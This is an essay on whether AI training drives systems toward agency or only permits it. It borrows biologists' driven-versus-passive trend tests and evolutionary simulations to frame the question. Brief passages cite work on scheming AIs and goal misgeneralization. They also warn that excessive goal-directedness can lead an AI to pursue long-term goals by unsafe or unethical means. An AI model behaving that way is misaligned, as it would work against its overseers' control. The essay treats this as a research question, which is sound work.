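# Does training drive AI systems toward agency, or only permit it?

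## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network that labels photographs takes in one image, returns a word such as "cat", and stops. A coding agent gets a description of a software fault and may then work for hours, reading files, editing them, running tests, and trying a different repair when the tests fail. Developers build both systems by the same basic method, adjusting a large set of numbers until the output scores well. But the image labeler has almost none of what researchers call agency, while the coding agent has a good deal, because it acts to bring about an outcome and takes account of later steps.

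Over the past few years, the average AI system has become less like an image labeler and more like a coding agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes agents as increasingly capable and reliable. Training may push systems toward agency on almost any task. Alternatively, agency may grow only where a task rewards it, and the average may have risen because early systems had so little agency that it could hardly fall.

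Biologists face a similar question about evolution. In *Evolutionary Trends*, an overview of how biologists explain long-term change, Gregory (2008) notes that organisms today are on average larger and more complex than those of the distant past, and warns that an increase in an average alone does not show what caused it. Biologists' terms for this problem, "driven" and "passive" trends, also apply to AI, but using them requires first explaining what training does and what agency is.

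### How training works

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large network has billions of them. Training repeats a short cycle. The network processes an example, and a formula turns its error into a single number, the loss. A calculation then finds the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, an update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. No step in the cycle explicitly involves goals or plans. The updates tend to strengthen any internal machinery that lowers the loss, whether it detects the edges of objects or evaluates consequences.

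Language models are first trained to predict text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The quick brown fox", the model returns a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens, and the training update raises the probability of "jumps", the correct next token. "Jumps" is then added to the text, and the next target is "over". The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. A model with only this training is called a base model.

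Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of a known right answer. The model produces an output or a series of actions, something rates the result, and the update makes highly rated behavior more likely. The rating may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. For a coding agent, the check may come only at the end of a long run. In the simplest form of the method, that score adjusts the probability of every action in the run. If the run succeeds, opening the right file becomes more likely, even if the agent opened it hundreds of steps before the end.

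This reach is called the reward horizon, the number of steps ahead that the training signal extends. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats text prediction as a kind of reinforcement learning in which each token is a complete episode, so the reward horizon is one token. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the horizon extends to the end of the episode. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to shorten it by scoring each action only on its immediate reward. In text prediction, the choice of a token is not rewarded for its later effects. But the network can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens, so an update may strengthen a computation because it helped predict a later token.

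A system's planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead it takes consequences into account, can differ from the reward horizon used in its training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimize, and allows that a model might care about what happens after it. A model's goal can also differ from what training rewarded. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins learns to pursue gold objects of any kind, because coins were the only gold objects in its training. Both goals earn the same reward there, so training on that reward doesn't favor either one. It also doesn't rule out a planning horizon longer than the reward horizon, provided that the extra foresight doesn't reduce the model's reward during training.

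### Agency as a matter of degree

A system's agency depends on how goal-directed its behavior is and how far ahead it plans. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts them when circumstances change. For example, a coding agent that loses a tool it was using looks for another way to finish the repair, whereas an image labeler given a blurred photograph simply labels it as it is.

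A system that pursues nothing and plans nothing has the lowest possible value, the floor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a similar zero point, in which "the absence of goals is a baseline state". Above it, they grade systems by the complexity of the goals they can handle, from systems that pursue one goal by a direct route to systems that generate their own goals.

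Many definitions of agency include more than this. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires a system to be goal-directed, persist over long periods, act with some autonomy and operate in open surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, generality and the power to affect the world. These properties matter a great deal for regulation, but much of what they describe comes from the people who deploy a model. Developers wrap models in scaffolding, extra software that supplies tools and memory and keeps the model working in a loop, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can have very different profiles in different surroundings. To isolate the effect of training, we have to compare models under the same scaffolding. That leaves goal-directedness and the planning horizon. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness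 in Language Model Agents* (2026) places goal-directedness "at the core of agency", and researchers have proposed several formal measures of it.

Capability is distinct from agency, so a rise in task success is not by itself a rise in agency. An image labeler, for example, can become far more accurate without coming to pursue any goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates capability from goal-directedness by experiment. It defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and it tests eight models on small construction tasks with simulated blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked with a noisy instrument. Most estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the entire task but much worse when it was one step toward building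 a tower, which shows that they did not fully use the ability they had. The models date from early 2025 and earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between capability and goal-directedness does not depend on them.

AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, pursues the single aim of winning, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade its goal complexity as low, one level below that of the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5. But AlphaGo searches many moves ahead, so it would rank well above the chatbot on planning horizon. Because goal-directedness and planning horizon can vary independently, anyone who claims that agency has risen should say which one they mean.

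### Driven and passive trends

In 1994, the biologist Daniel McShea distinguished between driven and passive trends across lineages. A lineage in biology is a line of species and their descendants. In AI, it can be the series of saved versions of a model in training, or a series of models that developers derive from one another. In a driven trend, forces push most lineages in the same direction, wherever they start. In a passive trend, the forces differ from lineage to lineage, but the average still rises, typically because the lineages began near a minimum and could spread only upward.

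The best-known illustration of the passive case comes from the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, and *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* retells it. A drunkard staggers at random along a sidewalk with the wall of a bar on one side. The drunkard can't move past the wall, so over time he tends to end up farther from it, even though he isn't trying to go anywhere.

Suppose many lineages start at zero, the floor. At each step, a lineage above the floor has an equal chance of moving up or down by one, and a lineage at zero has an equal chance of moving up by one or staying where it is. The average is 0.5 after one step, about 1.2 after four, and about 7.5 after a hundred. Lineages above the floor are as likely to fall as to rise, so the entire increase comes from the lineages at zero, which can rise but not fall.

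If the wall is removed and the coin is biased so that slightly under 54 percent of tosses come up "up", the average after a hundred steps is again about 7.5. The averages at that point therefore cannot distinguish the two processes. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, ran a fuller version of this comparison by computer, with lineages that could also branch and die out, and showed that a bias and a boundary each produce a trend. The two processes differ in what happens to the lowest values and in which way lineages far from the boundary move, and biologists built their statistical tests on these differences.

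The individual changes in a passive trend need not be random like coin flips, and natural selection need not be weak. "Passive" means that the forces point different ways in different lineages. Gregory compares a passive trend to the diffusion of particles, in which each particle moves for definite physical reasons but there is no common direction. A driven trend resembles iron filings pulled by a magnet. Selection can act everywhere in a passive trend, favoring larger bodies in one lineage and smaller ones in another. It can even maintain the floor, if animals simpler than a certain point do not survive.

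For AI, the "permit" reading is the passive one. On this reading, training puts strong optimization pressure on every system, but that pressure raises agency only when the task, such as a lengthy software repair, rewards it. Training on other tasks leaves agency unchanged or lowers it. For example, a model trained to give one-line answers may become less inclined to work through problems in stages. On the "drive" reading, most training raises agency, even on tasks that do not obviously call for it and in systems already well above the floor. Systems above the floor matter here because a system at the floor can only stay there or rise, so its rise fits either reading.

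### Three levels of the question

Researchers can test whether agency increases at three levels. They can compare copies of one network saved at successive points in a training run. They can compare a model with one that a developer built from it, such as a base model and the chatbot made from it. They can also measure whether average agency has risen across all models in use. An increase at one level does not establish an increase at the others.

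Gregory describes the mismatch in both directions. A trend can be passive overall even though every component lineage is driven, if some lineages are consistently pushed upward and others downward. A trend can also be driven overall while each component group only spreads out from its own lower limit. In AI, the first case would occur if reinforcement learning on software tasks steadily raised agency in each run, training on one-step classification steadily lowered it in each run, and the whole population of models showed no common direction.

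The average agency of AI models in use could also rise because developers withdraw old models and release unrelated new ones, even if no training run increased a model's agency. In biology, average complexity can rise in a similar way when simpler groups happen to die out and more complex ones appear, with no consistent increase within any lineage.

The cause of a trend must also be distinguished from its pattern. Suppose that training only permits agency, but developers set agentic tasks for nearly every new model. Agency would then rise from one model to the next, whether it started high or low, and the trend between models would count as driven even though its cause was the choice of tasks. Gregory makes the general point that calling a trend "driven" does not identify its cause, so evidence from successive AI models alone cannot settle what training does.

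### What each answer would predict

The distinction matters most for forecasts. McShea's 1994 example, which Gregory quotes, is the supposed trend toward greater intelligence among primates, which people often take as a sign that human intelligence will keep increasing. That inference is sound if the trend is driven, meaning that forces act on most lineages across the whole range of intelligence. If the trend is passive, most primate species, especially those at the high end like humans, would be "just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it".

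The random walk gives a numerical example of the remark. Both processes produced the same average over the first hundred steps, but they differ for a lineage that has already reached 20. With the biased coin, it gains 7.5 on average over the next hundred steps. With the fair coin and the wall, it gains almost nothing on average, because the wall is too far away to matter.

The question matters for AI safety. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unethical or unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal, and further training might increase it even when developers don't intend it to. McShea expects the maximum to keep rising in any diversifying group that has not reached an upper limit, whether the trend is passive or driven, so the most agentic AI systems could keep becoming more agentic in either case. The forecasts differ for ordinary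 systems, such as a translation model that its developer retrains every year. If training only permits agency, the developer can keep that model's agency near the minimum by choosing what to reward, but if training drives agency, the developer will have to counteract a push toward it in most rounds of training.

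## How biologists tell driven trends from passive ones

The argument behind the tests began with body size. Edward Drinker Cope, a nineteenth-century paleontologist, noticed that mammals had become much larger on average since the dinosaurs died out, and he attributed this partly to an innate drive toward larger size. In 1973, Steven Stanley proposed an explanation without such a drive. New groups of animals tend to start near the smallest size at which their bodies can function, so they can spread mainly toward larger sizes as they diversify. McShea built on this idea in 1994 when he distinguished driven from passive trends. In 1996, Gould argued in *Full House* that a passive spread away from a minimum also explains the growth of complexity over the history of life. The biologist John Maynard Smith called such a spread the "obvious and uninteresting explanation", according to *How evolution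 guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009).

Biologists have three main tests for telling driven trends from passive ones. They often combine the tests because, as Gregory notes, no single one is conclusive.

### The test of the minimum

The simplest test compares the lowest, average and highest values of a trait in a group at successive times. If all three rise, the whole distribution has shifted upward, which is evidence for a driven trend. If the average and highest values rise but the lowest does not, the group has spread upward from a lower limit, which is evidence for a passive trend.

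The random walk from the previous section shows when this test works. With a fair coin, about 8 percent of the lineages finish their 100 steps at 0, and 38 percent finish at 4 or below, so the minimum hasn't moved.

Suppose instead that 75 percent of steps go up. Each step then gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so the expected shift is 50. The standard deviation is 2 × √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 9. Fewer than one lineage in a million finishes at 4 or below, so the floor is nearly empty and the test correctly indicates a driven trend.

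After 100 steps, 55 percent of them upward on average, the expected shift is only 10, about the same as the spread. Many lineages take nearly as many downward steps as upward ones, and the floor stops those that would have gone below it. About 13 percent finish at 4 or below, and nearly 2 percent finish at exactly 0. A biologist who sampled 500 of these lineages would expect to find nine at the floor and would conclude that the minimum had not moved, even though every lineage had an upward bias at every height. The shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the spread grows only with its square root, so a weak drive eventually raises the minimum. After 1,000 steps, the shift is 100 and the spread about 31, and few lineages remain near the floor.

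North American mammals are a real example of a driven trend. Alroy (1998), in *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*, estimated the body mass of 1,534 fossil species from their teeth and matched 779 of them with an older species of the same genus. The younger species was heavier in 442 pairs, or 56.7 percent, and on average it was 9.1 percent heavier. The two species in a pair first appeared 2.6 million years apart on average. At that pace, the bias toward larger size is large enough to account for the whole increase in average mammal mass since the dinosaurs died out. But the smallest mammals stayed at about 7 grams throughout. A test of the minimum alone would have missed the bias, partly because it was weak and partly because, by Alroy's estimate, it was close to zero for the smallest mammals and strongest at around 75 kilograms.

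Yaeger doubts that even a strong drive must raise the minimum, as the test assumes. Single-celled organisms do not compete with mammals for the same way of life, so a strong upward push among large organisms need not remove the small ones. Large organisms even give microbes new places to live. The assumption comes largely from McShea's simulations, and Yaeger objects to two of their settings. A simulated lineage could change without branching, which has the same effect as a new species appearing and its ancestor immediately dying out. When McShea allowed change only through branching, the minimum rose almost too slowly to measure. The simulations also gave every lineage the same risk of extinction, although microbes live in enormous populations that rarely disappear.

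Suppose we change the random walk so that each lineage stays where it is and produces a descendant one step away, instead of moving there itself. As long as the founder survives, it remains at 0, and the minimum doesn't rise even if every descendant is larger than its parent. So a minimum that hasn't risen is weak evidence against a drive wherever old forms can persist beside new ones.

A rising minimum is better evidence, but it is not proof, since it can also come from the chance loss of the simplest groups.

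### Comparing ancestors with descendants

Gregory calls the direct comparison of ancestors with descendants the most powerful test. A biologist takes many ancestor-descendant pairs and counts how often the trait increased and how often it decreased. Away from the trait's lower limit, increases and decreases are about equally common in a passive trend, while increases are more common in a driven one.

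The pairs have to start well above the floor. In the fair-coin walk, a lineage that starts at 0 is above 0 after a hundred steps in 92 percent of cases, and it can never be below. Such pairs would look like evidence of a powerful drive, although the coin has no bias. Of lineages that start at 5, 60 percent end higher and 32 percent end lower. For lineages that start at 20, the floor has practically no effect: 46 percent end higher, 46 percent end lower, and the rest end where they began. The height needed depends on how far lineages typically move between ancestor and descendant, which in this case is about 10.

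Mammals may show the same distortion. *How many species have mass M?* (2008) describes a model by Clauset and Erwin in which a descendant's mass equals its ancestor's mass multiplied by a random factor. The factor is increasingly biased toward growth as the ancestor's mass approaches the lower limit for mammals. With settings estimated from extinct North American mammals, a simulation of 60 million years closely reproduced the sizes of 4,002 recent land species. The match failed when Clauset and Erwin left out the lower limit, the extra bias near it, or the higher extinction risk of large species. Alroy's data, however, suggest almost no bias among the smallest mammals. Whichever analysis is right, excluding ancestor-descendant pairs that start near the limit avoids the distortion.

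A weak bias takes many pairs to detect. If 55 percent of changes are upward, 20 pairs should give about 11 increases and 9 decreases, which is too close to an even split to show a bias. With 400 pairs, the expected number of increases is 220, two standard deviations above the 200 that an unbiased process would give. Alroy's 442 increases out of 779 lie almost four standard deviations above an even split. Longer intervals also make a bias easier to detect. In the walk with 55 percent upward steps, a lineage that starts at 50 has an 82 percent chance of being higher after a hundred steps and a 13 percent chance of being lower.

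The main difficulty in biology is matching species with their ancestors. Developers of AI models usually know which model they built from which, but the fossil record rarely preserves a species together with its ancestor. Alroy instead paired each species with an older one from the same genus. Wrong matches push the average difference toward zero, so they should hide a trend rather than create one. As a check, Alroy also paired the younger species with older ones drawn at random, keeping the gaps in time and size similar. The average difference fell to about a quarter of what it had been, which indicates that most of the effect came from change within lineages.

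Other biologists estimate the traits of ancestors from those of living species. Gregory warns that without fossils, these estimates are especially inaccurate when there is a trend.

This problem affects the most striking genetic result. Moya, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, applied versions of all three tests to 91 genomes of cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes. Their main measure of complexity is higher when a genome divides into more segments with more distinct mixes of the four DNA letters. To avoid the floor, they followed McShea's advice and counted only ancestor-descendant pairs in which both were above average in complexity. By this measure, complexity rose in 36 pairs and fell in 2. They concluded that the trend is driven, probably by natural selection, although they did not test for selection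 directly.

Their other measures gave less uniform results. One further measure of complexity rose in 33 pairs and fell in 5, another split evenly, 15 to 15, and the remaining three had majorities too small to be statistically significant. More troubling, two measures passed the test despite showing no trend over time. The share of the letters G and C in the genome rose in 68 pairs and fell in 8, and genome size rose in 68 and fell in 36.

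A likely reason is how the standard methods estimate ancestors. They take a weighted average of the living descendants, and an average is less extreme than the values that go into it. Among pairs that are all above average, descendants will therefore tend to exceed their estimated ancestors even if nothing drives them upward. The 36-to-2 count probably overstates the drive for the same reason.

In their version of the test of the minimum, Moya and colleagues compared 179 points on the family tree with the estimated starting value. By the main measure, 139 were above it and 40 below. This doesn't settle whether the trend was driven, because a passive spread that began slightly above a floor could also produce such a majority. The better evidence is that the main measure rose with distance from the root of the tree, both in the whole group and within subgroups. That supports a drive for some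 kinds of sequence complexity, but not for genome complexity in general.

### The subclade test and the sources of skewness

Biologists can also test for a drive using data from a single point in time. Driven and passive trends can both produce a skewed distribution, in which most species have low values and a long tail extends upward. The subclade test examines a group of related species, a subclade, whose values lie away from the floor. If the floor alone caused the overall skew, the subclade's values should be roughly symmetric, because its species were free to evolve in either direction. If a drive caused the skew, it should also have acted on the subclade and given it a long upper tail.

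The test applies only when the whole distribution is skewed, and it assumes a kind of drive that creates a tail. Far from the floor, a constant upward bias doesn't create one. If lineages start there at the same point and take a hundred steps, each with a 55 percent chance of going up, their distribution shifts upward but stays almost perfectly symmetric. A symmetric subclade therefore doesn't rule out every drive. Moya and colleagues could not use the skewness test on their cyanobacteria subgroups, because no subgroup lay reliably above the middle of the whole distribution.

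Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a division of the total skewness into three parts. Skewness depends on the average cubed distance from the mean, and cubing keeps the sign, so a few values far above the mean outweigh many slightly below it. For groups of equal size, with overall mean *M*, the average cubed distance equals the average over groups of

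(*m* − *M*)³ + *s* + 3(*m* − *M*)*v*

where *m* is a group's own mean, *v* is its variance, and *s* is the average cubed distance of its members from *m*. The term (*m* − *M*)³ gives the skewness between groups, which arises when a few groups lie far above the rest. The term *s* gives the skewness within groups, and it is the part that points to a drive. The term 3(*m* − *M*)*v* comes from unequal variances. It is positive when groups with high averages are also more varied, and Wang identified it as a new type of passive trend.

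Suppose one group has the values 1, 2 and 3 and another has 4, 8 and 12. The group means, 2 and 8, are equally far from the overall mean of 5, so the between-group part of the skewness is zero. Each group is symmetric, so the within-group part is also zero. But the six values together have a long upper tail. Their cubed deviations from the overall mean average 45, all of which comes from the upper group's wider spread. If the upper group is 6, 7 and 11 instead, it is itself skewed upward. The total is then 21, of which 3 comes from within the groups, so one-seventh of the skewness points to a drive.

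*Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species in ten groups. By its measures, a backbone is more complex if it has more vertebrae and if they are more evenly divided among its regions. The southern long-nosed armadillo, with 7 neck, 9 chest and 5 lower-back vertebrae, ranks as more complex than Hoffmann's two-toed sloth, with 6, 23 and 3, although the sloth has more vertebrae in total.

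The tests gave mixed results. Across the family tree, increases in complexity outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. They also tended to be larger where the ancestor was already complex, although this relationship was weak. A floor would produce the opposite pattern, with the strongest upward tendency among the simplest backbones. But the within-group part made up only about 25 to 32 percent of the skewness, and unequal variances made up the largest part. Li and colleagues concluded that the trend is mainly passive, with some driven change. That seems right, although the comparison of ancestors with descendants should carry somewhat less weight because Li and colleagues estimated the ancestors from living species.

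### How the answer changes with scale

Horses, once the standard example of steady growth, grew unevenly. Museums still show them in a line from a small, many-toed ancestor to the modern horse that leaves out most of the family. Their maximum body mass did grow nearly 60-fold, as Shoemaker and Clauset (2014) note in *Body mass evolution and diversification within horses (family Equidae)*. But MacFadden (1986), in *Fossil horses from "Eohippus" (Hyracotherium) to Equus*, estimated the mass of 40 fossil species and found that horses stayed between roughly 25 and 50 kilograms for about 32 million years. They then diversified, reaching 75 to 400 kilograms by about 10 million years ago, and the largest later weighed about 500 kilograms. Five of the 24 lineages that MacFadden traced became smaller.

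Gregory interprets this as growing diversity in some branches and periods, rather than a general tendency toward larger size. All living horses belong to the genus *Equus*. If the only survivor had been *Nannippus*, a dwarfed genus, hardly anyone would have seen a trend toward large horses. Still, the record isn't a clear example of a passive trend. If every lineage had changed size with no bias, about 12 of the 24 would have shrunk, but only 5 did. MacFadden also calls dwarfing the exception to the rule. But some lineages barely changed, so the number that shrank can't show whether there was an upward bias or how strong it was.

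Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, considers passive diffusion from a lower limit the best explanation of the rise in average size among mammals as a whole. The most common size has stayed small throughout mammal history and is about 100 grams today. Jablonski's explanation conflicts with Alroy's result, and the difference in scale explains only part of the conflict. A bias within North American lineages could coexist with a passive trend worldwide, but the bias Alroy found is strong enough to produce the continent's whole increase in average size without a lower limit.

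Some trends owe little to change within lineages. Jablonski describes a study by Huang and colleagues of hoofed mammals in Europe and North America, in which maximum size rose although lineages showed no overall tendency to grow. The likely cause was that large and small species split or died out at different rates. McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes this process, but other biologists include it in the broader category of "active" trends, so two researchers can agree on what happened and still classify the trend differently.

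Evolution within lineages and extinction can also work against each other. Gregory cites North American members of the dog family, whose lineages tended to evolve larger bodies and then became more prone to extinction. Comparing ancestors with their descendants would show a bias toward larger size in such a group, even if the loss of its largest species kept the average from rising.

### The dispute over the terms

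In 2000, Alroy criticized the division into driven and passive trends as too simple. The mammal data fit neither a uniform push nor a neutral process with a floor, because their upward bias was near zero at small sizes, strongest at intermediate ones, and possibly weak again among the very largest. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) quotes Alroy as writing that biologists should ask "exactly what mechanisms do govern demonstrable trends" and at what level they operate.

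McShea and Wang both argued for keeping the terms "driven" and "passive". Gregory finds them useful in practice because classifying a trend as one or the other shows which lineages follow it, and so where to look for causes. Wang's division of skewness also weakens Alroy's criticism, since it allows a trend to be partly driven and partly passive.

Mix raises a different objection, that the words "driven" and "passive" suggest more about causes than the tests can establish. Random processes also cause change, so "passive" is a misleading name for them, and "driven" suggests an agent with an aim. Mix thinks the useful distinction is whether change is consistently biased over some range of lineages and times. On that reading, Alroy's results add detail to the tests' findings rather than discredit the tests, because they give the size of the bias at each body mass as well as its direction.

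### Selection and constraint as causes

Knowing that a trend is driven doesn't tell us what caused it. Natural selection is the obvious candidate for a driven trend, and a physical limit for a passive one. In *The evolution of complexity without natural selection* (2005), McShea separated a trend's dynamics from its cause, which gives four combinations, since either selection or constraint could cause either kind of trend. A constraint here means a limit or tendency in how bodies develop and vary, as opposed to a difference in how well they survive and reproduce.

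| | Caused by selection | Caused by constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Driven trend | Larger individuals survive and reproduce better in most species, so most lineages grow | An animal's limbs start out alike, so almost any change makes them more different from one another |
| Passive trend | Animals below a certain complexity do not survive, while those above it can become simpler or more complex | An organism cannot have fewer than one cell, so single-celled lineages can only spread toward more cells |

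The least familiar combination is a drive caused by constraint, which McShea calls a trend of the fourth kind. Suppose an animal has ten identical limbs, and the length of each limb goes up or down by one unit at random in every period. The expected variance among the limbs is 1 after one period, 2 after two, and 100 after a hundred. The limbs become steadily more different, although none tends to grow or shrink and the animal gains nothing from the difference.

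Variance cannot fall below zero, but its expected value keeps rising by 1 in every period, however large it already is. In the random walk away from a floor, by contrast, the upward tendency disappears once a lineage is far from the floor. The tendency of variance to rise acts on all lineages at all levels, so it is a drive. If training raised agency because of how networks learn, even where agency earned no extra reward, that would be a drive of the same kind.

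Such a tendency may not produce an observable trend. McShea's principle predicts only that new variants will be more complex on average. Selection may then strengthen the tendency, leave it alone, or cancel it. Counts of fossils or genomes reflect the combined result, so they cannot isolate the effect of selection. To measure that effect, researchers need to run evolution a second time without selection, which they can do with simulated organisms.

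## Artificial evolution with selection switched off

To measure what selection adds to a trend, researchers need a null model, a comparison run that leaves out the suspected force and keeps everything else as similar as possible. Fossils can't supply one, because life on Earth evolved once, with selection at work throughout. Selection is also hard to remove from living populations, because some organisms always die before they can breed. In a computer simulation, however, the programmer can decide which organisms live and breed. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008) ran the same evolving population with and without selection.

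### Polyworld and its measure of complexity

The Polyworld simulation contains between 90 and 300 agents on a flat plane, with food growing in two patches at opposite ends. Each agent sees a row of pixels, and a small neural network turns that image into actions such as moving, turning, eating, mating and attacking. Every action uses energy, which agents regain by eating food or by killing and eating one another. When two agents meet and both try to mate, they produce an offspring whose genome combines theirs, with some mutations. The genome sets how many groups of neurons the network has, how large and how densely connected they are, and how fast the connections change with experience. An agent's genes spread if it survives and finds mates, and no formula scores the agents.

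The founders are identical, with networks close to the simplest the genome allows. They tend to run toward green, the color of food, but breed too rarely to replace themselves, so the population dies out unless it evolves.

Yaeger and colleagues measured the complexity of each network's activity over the agent's lifetime:

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*xᵢ* | *X* − *xᵢ*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, or how unpredictable its activity is. Each term in the sum is the unpredictability left in one neuron, *xᵢ*, once the activity of all the others is known. The measure is high when neurons do different things in a coordinated way.

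Three neurons that are each on half the time have 3 bits of entropy if they fire independently. Each neuron then has 1 bit that can't be predicted from the other two, so *C* = 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always do the same thing, they have 1 bit of entropy and each can be predicted from the others, so *C* = 1 − 0 = 1. If two fire independently and the third fires only when exactly one of them does, they have 2 bits of entropy and any two determine the third, so *C* = 2 − 0 = 2, the highest value that three such neurons can reach.

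### Replaying the births and deaths

Each experiment consisted of a pair of runs. In the normal run, agents bred and died as a result of their own behavior, and the program recorded the time of every birth and death. The random run started from the same founders. At each recorded birth time, the program bred two agents chosen at random, and at each recorded death time, it removed a random agent. The agents in the random run still saw and moved, so their networks had activity to measure, but nothing they did affected their chances of surviving or reproducing.

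The two populations therefore always had the same size and the same number of births. The amount of mutation was similar but not identical, because the genome also sets its own mutation rate. Most importantly, both populations started at the same floor, so the random run gives an estimate of how large a rise to expect without selection, a baseline that the fossil tests lack.

Yaeger and colleagues ran 10 pairs of simulations, each with one run under selection and one random run, for 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew significantly faster in the runs with selection. It then leveled off in those runs but kept rising in the random runs, where it was higher by about step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, complexity was significantly higher in the random runs, at around 0.33 compared with 0.275. In three of the ten runs with selection,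 it rose again after step 20,000 to about the level of the random runs, while in the other seven it stayed roughly the same.

### A level that is good enough

Complexity seems to have stopped rising under selection because the agents had become good enough at living in their world. Yaeger checked this by looking at where they fed. Efficient foragers spread themselves over patches in proportion to the food in each, so about 80 percent of the agents should have been on the patch that grew 80 percent of Polyworld's food. Under selection, the agents came close to this distribution by about step 4,000 and changed little after step 7,000, while in the random runs they never approached it. Once the agents could feed and breed reliably, most mutations made a working network worse, and selection removed them. The spread of complexity fits this explanation, since it clustered around one level in the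 runs with selection and varied widely in the random ones.

The random runs' later lead may depend on how Polyworld translates genes into neurons. Their complexity also leveled off, at about step 10,000, because by then roughly half the bits in their genomes were on and further mutation only shuffled them. The complexity of such a scrambled genome depends on the translation, and with a different one, the random runs might have leveled off below the selected ones.

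Selection stopped well short of the complexity the genome allowed, which is more informative. Yaeger also selected for complexity directly, by breeding only from a list of the most complex agents that had ever lived. Average complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs. But by about step 6,000, most of the agents were spinning in tight circles and ignoring both food and each other. Spinning probably raised the measure because it gave the network a varied but orderly stream of images. The behavior later became more diverse, but the agents still didn't look for food.

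A researcher who stopped the experiment at step 4,000 would therefore conclude that selection drives complexity up, while one who looked only at steps 10,000 to 20,000 would conclude that it keeps complexity down. Yaeger and colleagues describe evolution at this scale as entirely driven, "just not in a single direction". They use "driven" more loosely than McShea does, because selection in Polyworld pushes complexity up only in agents too simple to survive, and then holds it steady. They expect that selection would also push complexity down if its disadvantages outweighed its benefits, but they did not test this.

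Other simulations suggest that how much complexity is enough depends on the task. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (2013), Joshi, Tononi and Koch evolved agents to run through a maze and found that fitter agents had a higher minimum complexity. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015), Albantakis and Tononi evolved agents to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, and report that the agents evolved more complex networks when the task required more memory.

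Selection can also limit complexity when the method of evolution favors growth. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a program that evolves networks to compete in games. The program can add neurons and connections but never remove them. In five control runs, it picked the winner of each game at random. The networks in these runs ranged from much simpler to significantly more complex than the dominant strategies from normal runs. Selection had favored some added structure, but less than chance alone sometimes produced.

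### Longer histories and costly brains

Polyworld followed only one population in one habitat. *Evolution and complexity* (Miconi, 2008) considers the whole history of life and argues that the growth of complexity has been passive, because selection has not consistently favored it. Miconi accepts that selection has often favored complexity, for example in eyes and in the large brains of primates, which use too much energy to have evolved by chance. But selection has also favored simplicity. Cave fish have lost their eyes, and many parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors needed. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumor cells have become single-celled parasites that pass from one animal to another.

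Miconi also rejects the argument that competition generally forces rivals to become more complex. When researchers evolve competing programs together, simple opponents often defeat complex ones by exploiting a single weakness. In nature, simpler groups are often more successful. Bacteria have done better than all other life, and insects and their relatives have done better than vertebrates. A general push toward complexity would not explain why so few lineages became more complex.

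These examples show that complexity often falls, but Miconi doesn't count how often it rises or falls, so they can't show that increases and decreases are equally common. The success of bacteria is also weak evidence against a drive, since bacteria rarely compete with large animals. Still, the argument is compatible with the Polyworld results, and Yaeger and colleagues accept that the trend across the whole tree of life could be passive. They suspect that a world with more and richer niches would produce a large-scale drive toward complexity, but they haven't tested this.

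The energy that complexity requires matters too. In the Polyworld runs, Yaeger had turned off the energy penalty for extra neurons. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) compared evolution with and without such a penalty. The agents searched a grid for edible food and used color to tell it from poisonous food. In some worlds the colors changed with the seasons, so there were up to four times as many colors in one lifetime as in the static world. Some biologists think changing conditions like these favor larger brains.

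When larger networks used no extra energy, networks grew over 400 generations, and the number of seasons had no significant effect on their size. When larger networks did use more energy, evolution produced smaller ones that gathered about as much food. In that case, networks in worlds with four seasons grew at first but began to shrink after about 150 generations, and they ended up significantly smaller than in worlds with one or two seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues attribute this to frequent changes making foraging harder, which left the agents less energy to support a large network.

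Heesom-Green and colleagues also ran 20 populations with random fitness scores. These networks had about the same structure as networks of the same size that had evolved on the task, so the structure was probably a by-product of size. Network size declined in the random runs only when the researchers added a penalty for it. One likely reason is that mutations could add neurons but could not directly delete them. Some of the growth in the runs without energy costs may therefore come from the mutation settings rather than selection. That growth would be a drive caused by constraint, McShea's fourth kind of trend.

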